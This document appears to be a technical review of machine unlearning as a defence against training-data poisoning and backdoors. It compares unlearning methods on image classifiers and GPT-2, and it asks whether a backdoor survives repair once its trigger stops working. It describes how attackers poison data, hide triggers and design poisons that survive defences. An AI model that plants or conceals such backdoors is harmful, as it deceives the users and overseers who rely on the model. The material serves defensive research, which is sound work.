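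- Targeted poisoning makes an image classifier mislabel one particular test picture. The attacker slightly alters some training images and leaves their labels alone. The alterations are designed to push the weights in the direction that would make the model mislabel the chosen picture.
- Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on everything. The attacker first finds a set of bad weights, then designs images whose gradient at those weights cancels the gradient from the clean images. If training reaches those weights, nothing pushes it away again. The researchers put no limit on how much they could alter the images, and they admit that such an attack may not be realistic.
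- Gaussian poisoning adds faint random noise to training examples. It has no significant effect on accuracy and serves as a tracer, which lets the researchers check whether the model still carries any sign of the examples.

### Indiscriminate poisoning: unlearning against a fresh start

With 2.5% of the images poisoned in the indiscriminate attack, ResNet-18's test accuracy was 69.62%. Ten epochs of gradient descent on the retain set raised it to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. The poison had therefore lowered accuracy by 19.62 points, and gradient descent recovered 17.07 of them, or 87%. Whether that is a success depends on how much compute the retraining took.

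Pawelczyk and colleagues don't define their retraining column, but it almost certainly means training a new network for the same number of epochs as the unlearning method. Its values rise with the number of epochs, and an earlier version of the paper describes the improvement from gradient descent and SCRUB as "weaker than retraining with the same budget". The one reason for doubt is that the retrained network learns so quickly. It reaches 87% after two epochs, while retrained networks in the Gaussian experiments reached only about 90%.

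Test accuracy (in per cent) with 2.5% poison develops as follows over the first eight epochs:

| Epochs | Retraining | Gradient descent | SCRUB | CFk | EUk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.04 | 83.48 | 82.67 | 59.83 | 25.18 |
| 4 | 88.23 | 85.37 | 83.97 | 61.55 | 33.00 |
| 6 | 88.79 | 86.11 | 84.07 | 62.57 | 38.43 |
| 8 | 89.14 | 86.45 | 84.17 | 63.30 | 40.84 |

On this reading, training a new network beat every unlearning method at every computing budget. Two epochs of retraining gave slightly better accuracy than ten epochs of gradient descent, with a fifth of the computing. CFk and EUk left the network worse than the attack had, probably because they leave the poisoned earlier layers unchanged. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ ended at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing at random among ten classes.

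This comparison depends on how fast ResNet-18 learns. A new language model given a tenth of the usual training would be much worse than the original, so a developer could not use it as a replacement. For language models, repairing 87% of the damage with a tenth of the computing might therefore be worthwhile.

### The Gaussian-noise test

To make a Gaussian poison, the researchers take a training image, add a noise pattern ξ whose values come from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε, and keep a copy of ξ. The label stays correct. After training, they go back to the original image without the noise and compute g, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. They then calculate a score:

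I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

If the model was not trained on ξ, then g is independent of ξ, and the score behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noisy image aligns g very slightly with ξ, which moves the mean from 0 to some positive value μ and leaves the distribution otherwise nearly unchanged.

An auditor can test this by choosing a threshold that only 1% of never-used noise patterns exceed (2.33 on the bell curve). After perfect unlearning, 1% of the real patterns should exceed it too. For ResNet-18 with 1.5% poison, the share before unlearning was 2.8%, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.4. A shift that small reveals almost nothing about any single image. But the auditor has 750 images, and the average of that many random scores would typically differ from zero by only about 0.04. An average of 0.4 is about eleven times that, so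 the poisoned images are easy to detect as a group.

The results after ten epochs of unlearning, again with 1.5% poison, were:

| Method | Share of patterns above the threshold (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.0 (expected) | 89.9 |
| Gradient descent | 2.8 | 90.2 |
| CFk | 2.7 | 90.2 |
| EUk | 2.6 | 88.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4 | 85.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8 | 62.1 |
| Noisy gradient descent | 1.5 | 87.3 |

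Noisy gradient descent did best. It removed more than two thirds of the excess over 1% and lowered accuracy by less than three points. The remaining 1.5% corresponds to a μ of about 0.16, which is still four times the typical chance error for 750 images. The share fell from 2.0% after six epochs to 1.7% after eight and 1.5% after ten, though accuracy also fell slightly. The failure is therefore partly due to too little training.

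On GPT-2, the researchers added the noise to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They used a looser threshold, which 10% of fresh patterns exceed. With 2.5% poison, 14.3% of the real patterns exceeded it before unlearning. Noisy gradient descent reduced this to 11.0%, but accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for a retrained model. SCRUB reduced it only to 13.0%, with a similar loss of accuracy, and gradient descent and NegGrad+ had no effect.

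Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran the simplest membership inference test, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Most of the unlearning methods passed, but at low false-positive rates the test did no better than chance on the poisoned ResNet-18 even before unlearning, so passing it afterwards was not evidence that the poison had been removed. Loss is a poor clue because a good classifier also has a low loss on easy pictures it has never seen. The noise test avoids this problem because only training on a random noise pattern could make the gradient line up with it. Stronger membership tests correct for how easy each picture is, but they need hundreds of stand-in models, whereas the noise test needs one training run. However, the auditor has to plant the noise before training starts, so the noise test can't check a deletion request for ordinary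 data.

The noise test measures only whether traces of particular examples remain, because the noise never made the model do anything wrong. Such traces matter for privacy but not for removing a backdoor, so a model can fail the test even if its backdoor no longer works.

### What happened to the backdoor

None of the methods the researchers tried on GPT-2 removed the "Disney" backdoor. This is the most direct evidence on backdoor removal, but it comes from one trigger word, one model and 58 test reviews, each of which accounts for 1.7 percentage points.

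EUk's failure is also hard to interpret. The attack's measured success afterwards was 100%, but the model's accuracy on reviews was zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that resetting the last layers ruined the model's ability to generate text, and that one epoch of training wasn't enough to restore it. Because the model got every review wrong, the attack's success rate doesn't show whether the trigger still had any special effect.

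The experiment also didn't test an obvious repair, which is to restore the true labels of all 355 reviews and train on them. Neural Cleanse does much the same with a reconstructed trigger. The result is therefore evidence against the eight methods tested, but it doesn't show that a backdoor is impossible to remove when the defender knows every poisoned example.

The targeted attack on ResNet-18 provides even weaker evidence because it usually failed. The researchers picked 100 test pictures as targets, and in about 71% of cases the poisoned network still classified the target correctly, which left nothing to unlearn. Gradient ascent was somewhat effective against the attacks that worked, but test accuracy always fell by well over 10 points.

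### Two proposed causes

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two hypotheses for these failures. One is that poisoned examples move the weights much further than ordinary examples do, so a method with a limited number of steps can't fully reverse the change. They tested this by training a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from a clean ResNet-18. Adding 384 poisoned examples shifted its weights much more than adding 384 random clean ones.

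Their other hypothesis is that the poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data can't correct. Linear regression shows why this could happen. The loss on one example with features x and label y is ½(θ · x − y)², and its gradient is

(θ · x − y) x

This gradient always points along x, so each training step moves the weights along the features of the examples it uses. If the clean examples hardly vary in some direction, training on them hardly changes the weights in that direction, however wrong those weights are.

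The researchers built a synthetic dataset with this property. It has 10,000 examples with 1,000 features each. The variance of the last 950 features is 10,000 times smaller than that of the first 50, so gradient descent corrects errors along them about 10,000 times more slowly. The researchers added 1,000 examples poisoned with the indiscriminate attack and trained on all the data. They found that clean data pushed the weights in a direction nearly at right angles to the direction back to the clean solution.

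This fits the Neural Cleanse experiments, in which further training on clean images barely weakened most of the backdoors. But Pawelczyk and colleagues tested both hypotheses only in linear models, and their ResNet-18 results fit the second one badly. Their regression experiment used indiscriminate poisoning, the attack whose damage gradient descent on clean data repaired best in ResNet-18. The two results don't strictly conflict, because ResNet-18 may have regained its accuracy without its weights returning to what they would have been had it never been poisoned. The hypothesis also implies that a method has to use the poisoned examples. NegGrad+ uses them and never came close to removing the poison, so using them isn't enough.

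Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, give a reason to doubt that a large shift is decisive by itself. They studied how the number of noisy gradient descent steps needed to forget an example depends on its privacy loss, which limits how much the example could have changed the trained model. In their theorem, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the privacy loss, so an example with a hundred times the privacy loss needs a fixed number of extra steps, not a hundred times as many. The theorem assumes that the original training was also noisy, and it covers removing only one example at a time.

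They also found that ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set could pass a test based on loss barriers. A loss barrier is the rise in loss along a path between two sets of weights, and fine-tuning reduced it to about its normal level. Yet gradient descent, which is the same procedure, left the Gaussian noise on ResNet-18 fully detectable. So whether fine-tuning counts as successful unlearning depends heavily on the test.

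### How well the title holds up

The word "fails" in the paper's title is accurate in that no method matched retraining across all four attacks, but the results varied considerably. Gradient descent repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poisoning but had no effect on the noise. Noisy gradient descent removed most of the noise's trace from ResNet-18 but damaged GPT-2. Gradient ascent had some effect on two kinds of poison in ResNet-18, but the network's accuracy dropped from 90% to 62%, leaving it of little use. The abstract is milder than the title, reporting "some signs of being useful" and "limited benefit over retraining".

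Earlier researchers had found that SSD worked at least partly against visible triggers such as those in *BadNets*, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found that no setting of SSD removed their poisons. They attributed the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. That can't be the whole reason, because random noise isn't adversarial. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) suggest a better explanation in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, where they sort corrupted data by regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Images with the same trigger and the same wrong label are highly regular, and the network may store what it learned from them in a few specialised weights. Randomly mislabelled images have nothing in common, so their influence is probably spread over many weights. In their experiments, a successor to SSD called Potion removed trigger backdoors well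 but failed on random wrong labels. Gaussian noise patterns are independent of each other, so a method that looks for specialised weights would probably miss them. However, the "Disney" reviews do share a trigger, so regularity doesn't explain why unlearning failed on those.

Schoepf and colleagues' own method, REM, adds new neurons to the network, steers the influence of corrupted examples into those neurons and then switches them off. It performed well on random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes and a trigger backdoor, including when the defender had all the corrupted examples. They used small image classifiers and didn't test any of the attacks from the 2025 paper, so their results don't overturn that paper's.

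Unlearning can also leave traces of clean data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) examined models that had unlearned ordinary images and found that they still tended to recognise slightly altered versions of those images more often than retrained models did.

### A method that passes the noise test

In November 2026, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk published a method that does pass, called PINT, for "prefix-representation independence of the next token". In *Forget What Comes Next*, they report that PINT is the only method they compared that makes Gaussian poisons undetectable while keeping the language model nearly as capable as before.

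A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts the next token from it. To reproduce a memorised passage, the representation has to contain information about what comes next. PINT trains the model to remove that information on the forget set. It measures the dependence between representations and next tokens with a statistic called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

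HSIC = (1/m²) · tr(K H L H)

Here m is the number of positions in the batch, and K and L are tables comparing each pair of positions. K holds the similarity of their representations, and L holds a 1 if they have the same next token and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying by H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. The value is high when similar representations tend to precede the same token. Training minimises λ times this value plus a penalty for changing the representations of retained texts, where λ sets the strength of forgetting.

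Shkabrii and colleagues proved that the share of forgotten tokens the model still predicts correctly can exceed the level of guessing by at most C · √HSIC. The factor C depends on the model and could in principle grow as HSIC shrinks, but in their experiments it never grew enough to cancel the benefit of a smaller HSIC. They tested PINT in eight settings with models of up to 7 billion parameters, about twenty times the size of the GPT-2 model in the 2025 paper. On average, PINT offered the best trade-off between forgetting and usefulness.

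So the claim that no practical method can pass the noise test is out of date for language models. The backdoor result still stands, because the eight settings cover Gaussian poisons, personal information, hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text, but no backdoors. The formula also suggests that PINT would need changes to remove a backdoor. Suppose the forget set consists of the attacker's answers to the poisoned reviews, and every answer is the same word. Then every entry of L is 1, subtracting the averages leaves only zeros, and HSIC is zero before training begins. PINT would have nothing to remove, even though the trigger works every time.

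## What happens when only some poisoned examples have been found?

A developer who discovers an attack will usually have found only part of the poison. Large training sets hold too many examples for anyone to check, so the developer might closely inspect a random sample and use the poisoned examples found there as the forget set. Goel and colleagues called this task corrective unlearning. In their experiments, full retraining left the backdoor working even when the developer had found 80% of the poison, while a method that used much less compute removed it when the developer had found only 10%.

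They manipulated the training data in two ways. One was the white-corner backdoor described earlier, usually with 500 of 50,000 images poisoned. The other, label confusion, has no trigger. They swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10 (5,000 images in all), and on half the maple trees and half the oak trees in CIFAR-100 (500 images). They gave each unlearning method a random 10% of the manipulated images, then 20%, and so on up to 100%.

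The experiments used two measures. Corrected accuracy is the share of correct answers on new inputs of the affected kind, meaning images with the trigger or from the two confused classes. Retained accuracy is the share of correct answers on all other new inputs.

### Why retraining brings the backdoor back

If the developer finds and deletes 400 of the 500 poisoned images, 49,600 images remain, of which 100, or 0.2%, are still poisoned. All 100 have a white corner and the label "aeroplane", and hardly any clean images have a white corner, so a model retrained on this data will learn the same rule again. Goel and colleagues also ran an experiment that started with only 100 poisoned images, and these were enough to plant a backdoor.

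With 500 poisoned images, retraining brought no improvement in corrected accuracy until the developer had found more than 80% of them. That percentage is unlikely to be a general threshold. If 100 images can sustain a backdoor, a developer facing 1,000 poisoned images would have to find more than 900. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes existing methods in general as degrading rapidly below 80%. That description is too broad, because one of the methods in the original experiments worked when only 10% of the poisoned images had been found.

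With label confusion, retraining improved steadily as the developer found more of the manipulated images. Schoepf and colleagues attribute the contrast to how regular the manipulation is. The whole network can learn a shared rule from a few images with the same trigger, but mislabelled cats have less in common, so removing each one undoes a little of the damage.

Retraining on the retain set is therefore the wrong standard when that set still contains undiscovered poisoned images. Continued training on the retain set also failed to remove the backdoor. SCRUB failed too, because it trains the model to keep its old answers on that set, including "aeroplane" for the 100 undiscovered images. The right comparison is a model retrained without any of the manipulated images, which only an experimenter who planted them can produce.

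### Why SSD needs so few examples

SSD shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. It restored corrected accuracy when Goel and colleagues gave it only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. The model relies on much the same weights for 50 images with the same trigger as it does for 500, so a small sample is enough to locate them. The other 450 are still in the data that SSD uses for comparison, but they make up only 0.9% of it and barely affect the average. SSD also involves no training, so the model can't relearn the backdoor from the images that haven't been found.

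SSD did not reduce label confusion. Goel and colleagues plotted the importance ratio that SSD uses to select weights. A few weights had ratios as high as 800 for the backdoor, but no ratio reached 200 for label confusion. This fits their hypothesis that a few specialised weights link the white corner to "aeroplane", while the confusion between two classes is spread over many weights that the network also needs for other purposes. The number of mislabelled images can't be the whole explanation, because SSD also failed to reduce label confusion on CIFAR-100, where both manipulations covered 1% of the data.

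The repair took about two minutes on average, compared with 50 for retraining, but it lowered retained accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5%, and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, from 73.8%. The other methods raised it slightly. SSD was also very sensitive to its settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each case and kept the best.

A repeat of the backdoor experiment used PCam, a set of lymph node tissue scans that a network sorts by whether they show signs of cancer. The results were similar, except that SCRUB worked well even when little of the poison had been identified. PCam has only two classes, so moving away from the attacker's answer always leads to the right one. SCRUB's success on PCam is therefore weak evidence that it would work on tasks with more classes.

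### Potion: the same idea with less damage

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) suggested two reasons why SSD had damaged the models so much. One was that Goel and colleagues' method for choosing the settings favoured those that changed the model's answer on more of the known poisoned images. The attacker had relabelled images from all ten classes as aeroplanes, so about a tenth of the poisoned images, or about five of 50 known ones, really do show aeroplanes. A repaired model should still call these five aeroplanes, and the only way to change its answer is to damage it.

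Potion starts with a very high threshold for selecting weights and lowers it step by step, shrinking more weights each time. It stops when the model's agreement with the attacker's labels on the known poisoned images has fallen to a fifth of its original level. It ignores accuracy on the retain set, because that can fall even when unlearning is working. If the model correctly recognises a frog in an undiscovered poisoned image, for example, its answer no longer matches the attacker's label and counts as an error.

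The other problem was the importance ratio. Its denominator is an estimate, and if the estimate is wrongly close to zero, the ratio becomes enormous. If a weight's importance to the training data is really 0.01 but the estimate is 0.0001, the ratio comes out a hundred times too high, and SSD may shrink a weight that the network needs. Potion measures importance differently:

I(S, i) = average over the examples in S of |∂‖f(x)‖ / ∂θᵢ|

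Here f(x) is the vector of the network's outputs for image x, and ‖f(x)‖ is its magnitude. The formula measures how strongly each weight affects this magnitude, and it requires no labels. An earlier variant of SSD used the square of the magnitude, which produced more extreme values.

The table shows averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images and between 10% and 100% of them identified. "Poison healed" is the accuracy on triggered images as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison.

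| Method | Poison healed (%) | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Retraining | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| SSD | 83.4 | −5.7 |
| Potion | 93.7 | −1.4 |

When only one poisoned image had been identified, Potion healed 68% of the poison on average, while SSD healed none. On CIFAR-10, Potion took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining.

Potion depends on the network storing the trigger in weights that do little else, which seems to hold better for some triggers than others. On a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, Potion healed 97% of the poison when the trigger was a patch but 81% when it was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. With only one known example of the wave pattern, it healed 24%, compared with 14% without unlearning. On the full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it healed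 71% for the patch. The researchers left out label confusion because they saw no shared pattern that a method could remove.

### Relearning the poison in a part that can be thrown away

The neurons that REM adds to a network are meant to absorb the hidden poison that the model relearns when it trains on the retain set. The method works in four steps:

1. Add new, untrained neurons to the network.
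2. Train the original neurons away from the attacker's labels on the known examples, using no other data, until they agree with fewer than 20% of those labels. This lowers the model's ordinary accuracy.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the known poison with its wrong labels. Each image passes through all the original neurons but only a fifth of the new ones. The known examples all use the same fifth, and every other image uses its own random selection. Throughout this step, keep pushing the original neurons away from the known poison.
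4. Remove the new neurons.

In the third step, the network can most easily store the white-corner rule in the new neurons that the known examples share. A poisoned frog that hasn't been found uses a different selection of new neurons, but on average a fifth of them belong to this shared group. The network can therefore probably fit the frog's wrong label without changing the original neurons much.

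Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images. The table averages results across ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%, and three kinds of corruption: a trigger, confusion between two classes, and random wrong labels. They scored the model's predictions on the corrupted training images against the images' true labels.

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
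|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

Potion performs poorly here because two of the three kinds of corruption have no trigger, and on those it keeps shrinking weights until it badly damages the network. REM used the same settings throughout, which matters to a developer who doesn't know what kind of corruption has occurred.

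The networks in the table have half the usual capacity, so they memorise fewer wrong labels. With full-capacity networks, REM's accuracy on the corrupted images was only 65.4%, though retraining did worse, at 44.1%. REM also needs access to the whole training set and may train for up to a quarter as many epochs as the original training.

### Using links between examples

Label confusion is easier to repair when the examples are linked to each other. A graph neural network classifies an item, such as a research paper, using its own features and those of the items it is linked to, for example by citations. A manipulated paper therefore also affects how a network with n layers classifies other papers up to n links away.

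Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, used these links to repair such networks. Their method, Cognac, inverts the features of each known manipulated item and checks which other items' outputs change most. It treats these as affected and then alternates between two kinds of training. One works on the internal representations z, the lists of numbers by which the network describes each item. For an affected item v, one of its other neighbours p and a known manipulated item n, it minimises

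−log σ(z_v · z_p) − log σ(−z_v · z_n)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term is small when v resembles its neighbour, and the second is small when v differs from the manipulated item. The other kind of training combines gradient ascent on the known items' labels with ordinary training on the rest, using separate learning rates.

In the main experiments, the attacker swapped labels between two classes or added false links between them. With only 5% of the manipulated items identified, Cognac recovered most of the accuracy of a network trained on correct data, and it was eight times as efficient as retraining. In some cases, it also lowered accuracy on the other classes. In one test on a co-authorship network of researchers, accuracy on the affected classes rose from 44% to 79%, compared with 90% for training on correct data, but accuracy on the other classes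 fell from 90% to 82%.

Cognac assumes that linked items are usually alike, so an item's neighbours hint at its correct class. The photographs in CIFAR have no links, so Cognac does not directly help with the label confusion that SSD failed to correct.

### Tracing the poison from one wrong answer

Every method so far needs some known poison to start from. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start instead from a single input that the finished model gets wrong because of the attack, such as a stop sign that it calls a speed-limit sign. They then estimate how much each training example contributed to that answer. Apart from a sign convention, the influence of training example z on test input t is

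∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Roughly speaking, z has a strong influence on t if training on z moves the weights in a direction that also changes the loss on t.

Used alone, these scores often flagged many clean images in the experiments, and for some attacks they missed much of the poison. Δ-Influence therefore recalculates them for altered versions of the test image, each blurred, rotated or recoloured and given a random label. This breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. The scores of poisoned examples then fall for nearly every altered version, while those of clean examples show no consistent trend. The method flags the training images whose scores drop sharply in almost all versions, and the developer retrains without them.

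Li and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their method brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases, while the best competing detectors did so in three. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, it found 99.1% of the 500 poisoned images, but only 17.6% of the images it flagged were poisoned, which means about 2,300 of the roughly 2,800 flagged images were clean.

How much of the poison the developer had to find depended on the attack. For an attack that used a faint pattern covering the whole image, the developer had to find nearly all of it. Against Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that leaves the labels unchanged, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, yet retraining without the flagged images reduced attack success to zero. When the researchers removed the other 80.6% instead, attack success stayed at 100%. A few images were evidently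 responsible for the attack, so the number of poisoned images found can be a poor guide to whether retraining will work.

The starting point also matters in the same attack. When Li and colleagues traced influence from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image, they found only 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 poison, and the attack still succeeded every time. On CIFAR-100, either starting point worked. But starting from a misclassified image requires someone to notice the error first, which may not happen if the attacker rarely uses the trigger.

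### When clean examples end up in the forget set

Retraining without 2,300 clean images discards less than 5% of the training data, which does little harm. False positives are more serious with other methods. SCRUB trains the model away from its correct answers on those images, and SSD may shrink weights that the model uses to recognise similar images. When Li and colleagues applied different methods to the images that Δ-Influence had flagged, SSD and SCRUB removed the poison but lowered accuracy considerably, while retraining and continued training removed it with little loss of accuracy.

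This is almost the reverse of what Goel and colleagues found, because their forget sets contained no clean images but missed much of the poison. A developer who is able to retrain should therefore flag suspicious examples generously. A developer who uses SSD or Potion should include only examples that are almost certainly poisoned, and must hope the network stores the trigger in a few specialised weights.

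Using more than one misclassified input can reduce false positives. For a patch trigger on Imagenette, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49% with one input to 67% with five. Using ten instead of five made almost no difference.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) adds a safeguard for models that summarise text. The method runs gradient ascent on the examples that a detector has flagged, and every ten steps it scores the model's summaries of 500 clean documents. If the score drops below 95% of its original value, the method restores the previous saved version of the model. This limits the damage from false positives, but a good score on clean documents is no evidence that the poison has gone.

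### Attackers who know the method

Goel and colleagues did not test attackers who design their poison to survive a particular unlearning method, and they listed this as an open problem. Later results suggest that spreading the trigger over the whole picture may help such an attacker, since Potion was less effective against a wave pattern than against a patch. An attacker could also exploit the assumption that the known examples are representative by planting two triggers and making one much easier to find. A repair based on the easily found examples may then leave the other backdoor intact.

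*InstantForget* (2026) directly tests an adaptive attacker, though against a different kind of defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model is in use, the defence flags suspicious inputs and resets their internal features to neutral values. In the test, the attacker trained the model to keep the features of triggered inputs close to those of clean ones while still giving the attacker's answer. The defence still flagged many of the triggered inputs, but resetting their features no longer changed the answer, and the attack success rate stayed at 99.6%. This attacker controlled the training itself, which an attacker who can only add examples to a dataset cannot do.

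## Is a backdoor gone once its trigger stops working?

A backdoor may remain after its trigger stops working. Defenders usually judge a repair by the attack success rate of the original trigger, but a low rate doesn't rule out that some other input still produces the attacker's answer, that a little further training would bring the backdoor back, or that the model still answers incorrectly. Researchers have found all three problems. The evidence that backdoors return after further training is firmer than the evidence about other inputs, because more of the further-training experiments included a clean model for comparison.

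### The backdoor region and the backdoor direction

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that the attacker's trigger is only one of many ways to activate a backdoor. An image classifier's last layer computes a score for each class from the network's internal representation of the picture. Training on poisoned images teaches the earlier layers to give any picture with the trigger a representation that the last layer assigns to the attacker's class. These representations lie in a part of the representation space that Abad and colleagues call the backdoor region. Very different pictures can have similar representations, so other patterns, called alternative triggers in the paper, should also be able to place a picture's representation in that region.

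They estimate which way the trigger pushes by comparing averages. If φ(x) is the representation of a clean image and φ(x′) is that of the same image with the trigger, the backdoor direction is

d = (average of φ(x′) − average of φ(x)) / (length of that difference)

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) for clean images and (2, 5) for triggered ones. The difference is (0, 4), so the direction is (0, 1), and the trigger works by raising the second number. The representations in the experiments had 512 numbers.

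To check the direction d, the researchers shifted the representations of 100 clean images along it without changing the images. The average probability of the attacker's class was about 7% with no shift, about 90% at 60% of the shift the trigger would cause, and nearly 100% at the full shift. The direction therefore captures the trigger's effect inside the network, but it may not be specific to the backdoor. In a clean network, shifting a frog image's representation towards that of an average aeroplane would presumably also make the network classify it as an aeroplane.

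### What still worked after repair

The experiments used the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and the networks ResNet-18 and VGG-19. The researchers planted backdoors with four attacks, poisoning 5% or 10% of the training images. BadNets adds a white square, Blend mixes in a faint picture of Hello Kitty, WaNet slightly warps the image, and Input-Aware generates a different pattern for each image.

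For each test image, they then searched for a limited change that would make the model choose the attacker's class and move the representation along d. On unrepaired CIFAR-10 models, the search succeeded for 92% to 100% of images.

They repeated the search after two kinds of repair. BAN trains the model on clean images while deliberately disturbing its neurons, on the theory that such disturbances push a backdoored network towards the attacker's class. NAD (neural attention distillation) trains the model to match a clean network's intermediate activity. In this test, the clean network had learned from the whole unpoisoned dataset. A real defender who had such a network could simply use it instead. The researchers tested these repairs only on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, where chance is 10%. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer, in per cent:

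| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Searched inputs after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Searched inputs after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

They also tried a repair in which the defender knows the real trigger and trains the model on triggered images with their correct labels. The original trigger's success fell close to chance for every attack except Input-Aware, but the inputs found by search often still worked. Training on those inputs with correct labels barely helped either. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the same inputs still succeeded 98% of the time, and a new search succeeded 97% of the time.

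Abad and colleagues conclude that these repairs remove the trigger and leave the backdoor region intact. The results fit that explanation, but also a simpler one.

### The missing comparison

Even a classifier with no backdoor can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to cause a particular mistake. The searched inputs closely resemble adversarial examples, because the search calculates a separate change for every image. A backdoor trigger is more convenient for an attacker, who can use one pattern or one fixed procedure on any image.

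Abad and colleagues do not report running the same search on clean models in the main text or the appendices, so it is unclear how much of the 63% to 87% comes from a surviving backdoor. They tested clean models only with the original triggers, which worked at about chance level.

The size of the permitted changes makes this gap more serious. The main experiments allowed each colour value to change by up to 32 steps out of 255, about an eighth of the range. An appendix lists 8 steps as the default, and the tables for BAN and NAD don't include a limit. The 32-step limit seems more likely for those tables, because a plain search restricted to 8 steps succeeded on only 22% of images for the unrepaired Input-Aware model, compared with 85% in the table after NAD. A 32-step limit allows substantial changes. On a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the altered CIFAR-10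 images scored about 0.2 against the originals, while images with the BadNets square scored 0.94.

Other results in the paper suggest that ordinary weaknesses play a part. WaNet's trigger worked on only 60% of images in the unrepaired CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, but the search reached 100%. If the search mainly used the backdoor, one would expect it to do best where the backdoor was strongest. A plain search for the attacker's class, which did not use the backdoor direction, did about as well as the guided search. With a limit of 32 steps, the plain search succeeded on 99.9% of images for BadNets on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.8% for the guided search.

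Abad and colleagues reply that guidance makes the search use the same internal direction as the trigger, and their measurements show closer alignment. However, they measure the direction just before the last layer, where moving along it raises the score of the attacker's class. Any successful attack targeting that class has to raise the same score, so some alignment is expected. Their formal definition has a similar problem, because at one point it defines the backdoor region as all representations that the last layer assigns to the attacker's class, which would include those of genuine aeroplanes.

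### Searches that included clean models

A backdoored model that hasn't been repaired can respond to triggers other than the original one. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed this in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They gave five people with basic knowledge of machine learning, who didn't know the original triggers, a tool that made a classifier's weak points visible, and asked them to build trigger patches from what they saw. The patches worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones, which served as the control. Each patch worked across many images, as a trigger usually does.

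For repaired models, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, supply the comparison that the 2026 experiments lack. They searched for one small change that, when added to the original trigger, would make it work again across images. The limit was 5% of the pixel range, or about 13 steps out of 255. The table shows their success rates in per cent, averaged over several attacks and repairs:

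| Network and data | Clean model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 |
| Average | 61.7 | 79.3 |

Repaired models were easier to fool than clean ones in every row, so something of the backdoor probably remained. But most of the attack's success came from a weakness that clean models share. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the difference between the two was only nine points, and the clean model failed 85% of the time with less than half the pixel change that Abad and colleagues allowed in their main experiments. The two searches and training set-ups differ, so the figures can't be directly subtracted. Still, success rates of 63% to 87% on repaired models are not by themselves a sign of a backdoor.

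Zhu, Liang and Wu also looked for remains of the backdoor inside the models. They identified the neurons most affected by the trigger and measured how similar their activity on triggered images was in different models. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over the network's layers of

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean)

where each S is a model's similarity to the original backdoored model. The result is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the backdoored one. Many repaired models had almost no attack success but still scored high, and those with higher scores were usually easier to attack again. A defender can't easily use this measure on a downloaded model, since it requires the trigger and a clean model for comparison.

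### Backdoors that return after brief retraining

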